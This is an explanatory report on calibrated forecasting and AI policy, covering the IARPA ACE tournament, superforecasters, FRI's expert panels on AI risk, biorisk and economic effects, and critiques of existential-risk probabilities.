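# Calibrated forecasting in government AI policy

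## What calibrated forecasting is and what the ACE tournament showed

Calibrated forecasting means stating the chance of a future event as a number, checking it against what happens, and using the record to decide whose forecasts to trust. Weather forecasters have long worked this way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent much of his career applying the practice to politics. He, the company Good Judgment and the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) argue that officials who make AI policy should receive such forecasts, with experts' numbers shown beside those of people with a proven forecasting record. Much of the evidence for the proposal comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015.

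In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs could work. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the chiefs put the odds at roughly 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took it as something better.

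Vague phrases like "might happen" also protect the forecasters who use them. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*, and a forecaster who seems to have been wrong can always reply that the event nearly happened or will still happen. Such forecasts can't be scored for accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser observed in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence agencies had no systematic check on the accuracy of their own estimates.

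### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. If events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, those forecasts average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

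Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Stating 90% for events that have a 70% chance raises the average score to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of all events given a 70% probability happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose 40 of 100 possible events occur. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives 70% to fifty of the events, of which 35 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which five happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated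 but scores 0.15. The 0.09 difference is resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) expresses the Brier score as calibration error, minus resolution, plus a "variability" term that depends only on how often the events occur (0.24 here), not on skill.

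Tetlock first scored political experts on a large scale in a study of 284 experts and about 28,000 predictions, which he published as a book in 2005. According to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves ("foxes") beat those who relied on one big theory ("hedgehogs"), and formal statistical models beat both. Tetlock and colleagues note that the experts had little reason to do their best, because he had promised them anonymity and ran no contest with public winners. The study therefore left open how well people could forecast if they tried, and it doesn't prove that expertise is worthless, though people often cite it as proof.

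### How the tournament worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took up that question in 2010 with its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. The goal, according to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* page, was to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts" by finding better ways to draw out, weight and combine many people's judgments. IARPA paid five teams to compete. Each team recruited its own forecasters, asked them the same questions as the other teams did, and sent a combined forecast to an independent evaluator every day.

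The tournament had roughly 100 to 160 questions a year and more than 500 in all. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012; others were about oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. The teams had to beat the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts. Their target was to improve on it by more than 50%, according to the official case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*.

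One of the teams was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It started with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and paid them $150 for the first year regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. The project ran experiments inside the tournament by randomly assigning people to different kinds of training and ways of working.

The training took about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to start from how often events of the same kind (the reference class) happen, to average available estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Tetlock and colleagues credit it with improving forecasts by about 10%. Some forecasters also traded in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Others worked in teams of up to 25, sharing news and criticising each other's reasoning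 on a website. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that working in these ways improved forecasts by roughly another 10% compared with working alone.

At the end of the first year, the project picked its top 2%, 60 forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have moved back towards the average in the second year, but they did not. Mellers and colleagues report these average scores for the second year, on questions open for at least a month. ACE added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles the figures above. Always saying 50% therefore scores 0.50 here, and the worst possible score is 2.

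| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a person who is 80% confident every time, and right 80% of the time, would score 0.32, around the middle of the field. Someone who is 93% confident every time, and right 93% of the time, would score about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters.

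It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy across the whole project. Better forecasters also scored higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. But the project could not assign past success at random, so the superforecasters' lead combines ability with effort, capable teammates and perhaps the effect of being called a superforecaster. Tetlock and colleagues listed the effect of the title as something still to test.

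The largest single gain came from the statistical methods used to combine forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues put their benefit at 35% over a plain average, more than that of training or teamwork. The project's formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, averaged the forecasts as odds, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremizing. It did this because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. If several people reach 70% for partly different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. Extremizing raises the odds to an exponent, which the project estimated from data. An exponent of 2, for example, turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or 70% into about 84%.

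### What the project achieved

By the end of ACE, the Good Judgment Project had beaten the benchmark by more than 70%, according to the official case study, a larger improvement than the other four teams' combined. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that by the end of the first year the project had reached the accuracy IARPA required for the final year. For the first two years, Tetlock and colleagues report that the project led the control group by 60% and the rival teams by 40%, and that its best formula was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

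All these percentages make sense only relative to a baseline. For the 60% figure, the baseline was the average forecast of volunteers who worked alone and had no training. That is a respectable baseline, since a crowd's average usually beats a single judge, but the volunteers were not intelligence analysts. IARPA measured improvement in Brier scores, so "70% better" does not mean that the project got 70% more questions right.

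The forecasters were well calibrated, but not perfectly. In the first two years every group was somewhat overconfident, with the worst errors at the top of the scale. When forecasters said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. Some events surprised everyone. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and gradually lowered their estimates over the following months. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the trained teams scored worse (1.44) than the untrained people working alone (1.31).

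### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about ACE is that superforecasters using only public information were 30% more accurate than analysts with access to secrets. The claim originated in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013, which cited an unnamed participant in the project.

The nearest thing to a source is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. They compared the project with the intelligence community's own prediction market, which ran on a classified network and used points instead of money. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate that the market collected 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, report that the project's best method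 was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. But they add that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, and they do not know what he had seen.

The 34.7% figure compares the project's whole pool of poll respondents, thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, with a prediction market of analysts that apparently had little trading. The respondents' forecasts were also combined using the weighting and extremizing formula. In the most thorough review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) conclude that this formula explains part of the gap (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two are its founders' forum names). When Goldstein's group compared prediction markets for both groups, the volunteers and analysts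 performed about equally well, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's group had also chosen the winning formula after seeing the results, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), the same reviewers put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

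The market may not have represented expert opinion. Its users picked their own questions, and as one commenter on the Arb review remarked, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried a more direct test by having five outside analysts read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities that the wording implied. The market was more accurate than the reports. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers' estimates of what the reports meant correlated almost perfectly with their own opinions, so the study may have measured the readers' accuracy rather than the reports'.

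It is still impressive that volunteers with public information did about as well as people with clearances, and that the project's best formula did better than the classified market. No published data show how the analysts would have done with the same formula, or how superforecasters alone compared with them. The limited evidence from other studies favours combining forecasting experience with subject expertise. IFP reports that on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3%, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a tournament on long-term risks, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on its near-term questions.

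### What ACE did not test

Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. ACE therefore provides very little evidence about forecasts five or ten years out. Even within a few months, earlier forecasts were less accurate. Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, where lower is better.

The tournament could not test forecasts of very rare events either, though for a different reason. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a thousand, a forecaster who says one in a hundred scores on average less than 0.0001 worse on the basic Brier score than one who gives the true chance. That tenfold error could matter enormously to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, but five hundred questions are too few to reveal it.

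Most of the questions also asked what would happen, and few asked what would happen if a government took a particular action. IARPA did want probabilities for contingent events, and the project posed some conditional questions, but a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes about. Scoring also requires precise wording and a deadline, and policymakers' concerns often have neither. Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, gave Popular Science the example of an official assessment that "friction" over Taiwan would grow, which is meaningful to policymakers but impossible to score. Good Judgment handles this by breaking a vague concern into a cluster of narrow questions, though someone must still judge whether the cluster captures the concern.

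Finally, the tournament scored only probabilities. IARPA did not compare the decisions officials made with the forecasts to those they made without them, and none of the national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues later interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from prediction polls in a finished intelligence report.

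## The case for giving AI policymakers calibrated forecasts

Officials rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, who works on strategic foresight, wrote in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that "every policy is a prediction". A government that imposes sanctions on Iran expects them to slow its nuclear programme. A government that makes AI companies test their models before release likewise assumes that the tests will catch dangerous models and that the delay won't do too much harm. Advocates of calibrated forecasting want officials to be given such assumptions as probabilities, so that people can compare them beforehand and score them afterwards.

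Experts rarely give policymakers calibrated forecasts. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock told a conference there in June that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. The Joint Chiefs used "fair chance" to mean about 30% when they assessed the Bay of Pigs plan. When Good Judgment asked people in its training workshops what that phrase meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, according to the company's *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*.

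Tetlock's explanation is that well-known experts have little to gain from giving a probability. "The best they can do is tie," he told the conference, and if they are wrong, they lose status. If he is right, officials can't expect experts to volunteer probabilities and will have to ask for them.

### Scenarios and short-run questions

AI policy often depends on what will happen over a decade or more, but ACE showed only that people can forecast months ahead. Scoblic and Tetlock accept that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing on questions three to five years out, and that many of the questions officials care about are too vague to forecast. For example, "Will AI threaten national security?" fails the "clairvoyance test". To pass, a question must be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means.

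Scenario planners imagine several very different futures and work out how each could come about. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND, a US defence research organisation, to think about nuclear war, for which there was no useful history. But officials can't tell from the scenarios which future to prepare for. A 2020 RAND report on China offered four, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Detailed stories also seem more likely than they are. People may rate a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

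Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. Analysts would write a cluster of short-run questions for each scenario, choosing events that are more likely in that future than in the others. For a scenario called "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China will control Itu Aba, an island Taiwan holds, by the end of 2020, and whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023. The answer to one question is weak evidence, but if the forecasts across a cluster all move the same way, officials should reconsider their strategy.

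Officials could use Bayes' rule to update their estimates of AI progress. Suppose they put the chance of very rapid progress at 25%, and a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving next year if progress is that rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the milestone arrives, the probability of very rapid progress rises to (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 50%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 14%. Officials can also update before the year ends. These numbers imply a 30% chance of the milestone. If new information led forecasters to raise that to 45%, the probability of very rapid progress would rise to about 30%, assuming the information affects that probability only by changing the chance of the milestone.

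The 60% and the 20% are the weak point because both are judgments about how the milestone relates to the scenario, and only one of the two worlds needed to check them will ever exist. Using two milestones that nearly always arrive together would also count the same evidence twice, which is one reason Scoblic and Tetlock want varied questions. ACE provides good evidence that forecasters could answer the short questions well, but little evidence about whether anyone can choose the right ones.

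Good Judgment sells the approach to public- and private-sector organisations. The company's *A Better Crystal Ball* page lists its services as a monitoring tool called FutureFirst, custom forecasts by superforecasters, and training.

### Why FRI asks both experts and superforecasters

Policymakers "routinely consult experts", as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) observes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and they are unlikely to stop. Experts know the subject, but few have a forecasting record. Superforecasters do have one, though mostly on geopolitics. FRI, where Tetlock is chief scientist, usually asks both groups the same questions, so an official who sees both sets of forecasts doesn't have to decide in advance whether subject knowledge or a forecasting record matters more.

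Comparing superforecasters' and experts' forecasts also helps to show where they disagree. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers forecasts from the XPT, FRI's 2022 tournament on long-term risks. Superforecasters put the chance that a natural pathogen would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, and biorisk experts put it at 0.85%. For engineered pathogens, superforecasters put it at 0.8% and experts at 3%. Since the groups roughly agreed about natural pathogens, an official could ask each to explain the difference on engineered ones, though the gap doesn't show which group is right.

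FRI's main project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). At its launch in June 2025, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI calls the survey monthly, had completed nine waves by June 2026, and plans to continue into 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that FRI repeated a question from the first wave in the eighth to see how opinion had changed.

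FRI generally reports each group's median answer. It doesn't merge the groups into one number or push the result towards 0 or 1, as the Good Judgment Project did. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and their explanations from the first three waves total 1.7 million words. LEAP therefore shows the range of opinion more than it provides a single best estimate, which was ACE's goal.

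Some of its questions need careful reading. FRI describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asks what share of the panel will say in 2030 that each description fits best. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". FRI at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. (A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning.)

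### What the panel expected in mid-2026

The ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026) covered major risks. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, which implies an overall chance by that year of roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

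Fifty deaths is a low bar, since one air crash could meet it. FRI also asked about a far worse event, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for one where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
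|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow world. Forecasters on both sides wrote that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything on this scale could happen.

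These figures matter to an official deciding how much to spend on preparing for rapid progress. They don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, because a world with slow progress may differ in other ways. The risk would also depend on how a government slowed progress.

The panel also forecast whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only first releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. The clairvoyance test requires rules like that, but an official who wanted to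 know whether governments would start intervening would surely have counted the suspension.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

An official can't tell from a forecast of disaster which policy would help. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, judges disaster management by the harm it avoids. By her standard, 4,000 deaths where there might have been 100,000 is a success. *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among FRI's methods for finding promising policies. These forecasts are an attempt to estimate avoided harm in advance. Forecasters give one probability for an outcome if a government adopts a policy and another if it doesn't. The difference is their estimate of the policy's effect.

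Forecasts can show a policy's effect only if forecasters treat the policy as a cause rather than as evidence of risk. Governments tend to tighten biosecurity after a scare, so news that a government had done so might reasonably make a forecaster more worried about an epidemic, even if the new rules work. Researchers therefore have to ask forecasters to imagine changing only the policy.

FRI applied the method to biological weapons in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change under thirteen scenarios for what language models could do.

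The median expert's starting figure was 0.3% a year. According to FRI's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI instead let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus, the figure was 1.25%. It then fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and guarded against attempts to get round their safety rules, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

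The safeguards lower the annual risk by 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum in the question, the safeguards would prevent an average of 0.0085 × 100,000 = 850 deaths a year, though most years would have no epidemic. This estimate assumes that AI has reached the level in the scenario, that the safeguards work as the experts imagine, and that the difference between the two medians is a fair measure of the safeguards' effect.

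The expected harm also depends on the number of deaths per epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that AI could raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, also an increase of 0.85 percentage points. Righetti equates this increase with 12,000 extra deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the same increase would mean 850 extra deaths a year, or about $7 billion at the same value per life. A safeguard that cost $20 billion a year would look cheap on the higher estimate but wasteful on the lower one.

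There is also reason to doubt the 0.85. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched them. Taken at face value, the experts' answers implied that the risk had therefore risen to about 1.5%. Yet when FRI surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists some months later, their median forecast for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The later panel had a larger share of superforecasters, but that doesn't obviously explain the lower figure, since the generalists in the first study gave much the same answers as the experts. Perhaps the first group overestimated how much success on a written test would matter in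 practice. If so, the safeguards would prevent fewer deaths than the 0.85 suggests.

FRI ran the later survey alongside a trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. AI made no significant difference. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their forecasts moved noticeably closer together. Tetlock and Scoblic also argue that precise questions can moderate polarised debates because people are held accountable for their predictions. Good Judgment Open's *Polarization v. Prediction* (2016) was an attempt to test this idea on the Iran nuclear deal. The biorisk result is encouraging, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

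### Growth, jobs and retraining

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by FRI with academic and Federal Reserve coauthors, surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected the US economy to be growing at 2.5% a year in 2050, or 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. The extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. In the rapid case, the economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

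The groups largely agreed about the pace of AI progress. Economists gave a 61% chance that progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. The economic effects were much less clear. Even when told to assume rapid progress, economists gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2050. Some expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, or to run short of power and chips, while others expected scientific breakthroughs to push growth well above past rates. So even an official who knew that AI would advance rapidly would not know whether to plan for slow growth or unprecedented growth.

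The researchers also asked about six policies separately. Economists expected that, if AI progress was rapid, a retraining programme for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2030 and one point to labour force participation, or about 2.76 million people. That would reverse a little under a third of the fall in participation they expected by then. Nearly 72% of economists supported the programme. They expected a universal basic income to lower participation by two points, and 37% supported it, compared with 48% of the public. A job guarantee had support from 14% of economists and 57% of the public.

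Forecasts like these give a minister specific claims to dispute, but very few of them will ever be checked against events. The retraining forecast can be checked only if the programme is adopted and progress is rapid. Economists gave adoption a 10% chance and rapid progress a 14% chance, so if the two are independent, there is about a 1.4% chance that both will happen. Even then, nobody would see how the same economy would have done without the programme.

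## Whether forecasts about AI are accurate enough to guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that such estimates are guesses, and that stating a guess as a number makes it look better founded than it is. People cite these numbers to support burdensome laws, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should be able to explain to the people burdened by such laws why it believes the danger is real.

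Forecasters estimating the risk of extinction caused by AI have no comparable cases and no tested theory to rely on. By contrast, an insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk with records of similar drivers. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Tetlock has argued that even an apparently unique event, such as Greece leaving the euro, belongs to some broader class, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the classes people suggest for AI, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

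A forecaster's track record gives officials very little evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to tell the two apart by their Brier scores. That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as competitors in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough, which is still about 160 times as many as ACE asked.

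Waiting to see what happens does little to show whether a forecast of a rare event is accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, the median expert put the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. If an official initially thought the two rates equally likely, ten years without an epidemic would raise the probability they gave the lower rate from 50% to only 53%.

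This is a reason to doubt low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor set underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. But they also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", which is a forecast about extinction that nobody can score. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible advice about precautions with few downsides, but it doesn't help an official decide on one with serious downsides that would be worthwhile only if the risk were high.

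Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to all forecasts about AI. They think forecasts of test results and economic effects can be useful, because someone who has predicted several such milestones well will probably predict the next ones well too. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus similarly argues that probabilities let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the milestones that are easiest to score may not matter. They agreed with Metaculus forecasters, who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams, which they think are a poor measure of whether AI can do a person's job. Narayanan later co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which covers topics such as benchmark scores, investment and electricity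 use rather than extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor call FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) the best exercise of its kind, but still cite its results as evidence for their own position. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. FRI gave prizes for good written explanations because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

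The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them at 0.25% or below and another quarter at 12% or above. Few forecasters changed their minds after months of debate.

The superforecasters and experts seem to have disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do, rather than how fast it would arrive. In an account written with FRI, Rose Hadshar reports a follow-up survey that asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median forecast rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold.

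FRI couldn't score forecasts for 2100, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants who predicted others well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median chance of extinction was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate, because the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did well mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and as Hadshar notes, they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

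The two groups agreed more about what to do. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Officials might therefore not need to know which group is right when deciding how to spend a little more money, but they would need to know when considering a halt to AI development.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

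By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons and carbon capture to AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes these answers as a chance to compare the accuracy of superforecasters and domain experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall but differed on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%.

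Forecasts of 9.7% and 24.6% are poor when the event happens. On a yes-or-no question, they earn Brier scores of 0.82 and 0.57, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The experts did better on AI, which also shows why an official shouldn't choose between groups by their overall scores. Still, benchmark scores tend to rise together when AI improves, so several wrong forecasts about them may come from one mistake about the pace of progress.

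Later results point the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panelist, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The table gives some of the comparisons, with the FrontierMath forecast taken from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

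| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
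| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's comparison is only a partial scoring of the panel, and its timing favours his conclusion. When he wrote, the deadlines for three of the four forecasts in the table had not yet passed. An underestimate can become obvious years before the deadline, but nobody can confirm an overestimate until the deadline passes. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. If that is far too high, it won't count against the experts for years. The FrontierMath result was still a very large miss. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and AI reached that score more than four years early.

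Forecasters were better at predicting AI's effects on the economy. Most expected no large change in growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI, according to *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US government paper that uses Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026. At first they adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently their forecasts have been close. Forecasts might therefore be more reliable for a labour ministry than for an agency preparing for new AI capabilities. But a forecast of little change is easy to get right while little is changing, and these forecasts haven't yet been tested in rapid disruption.

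### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems, and people had solved only one. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

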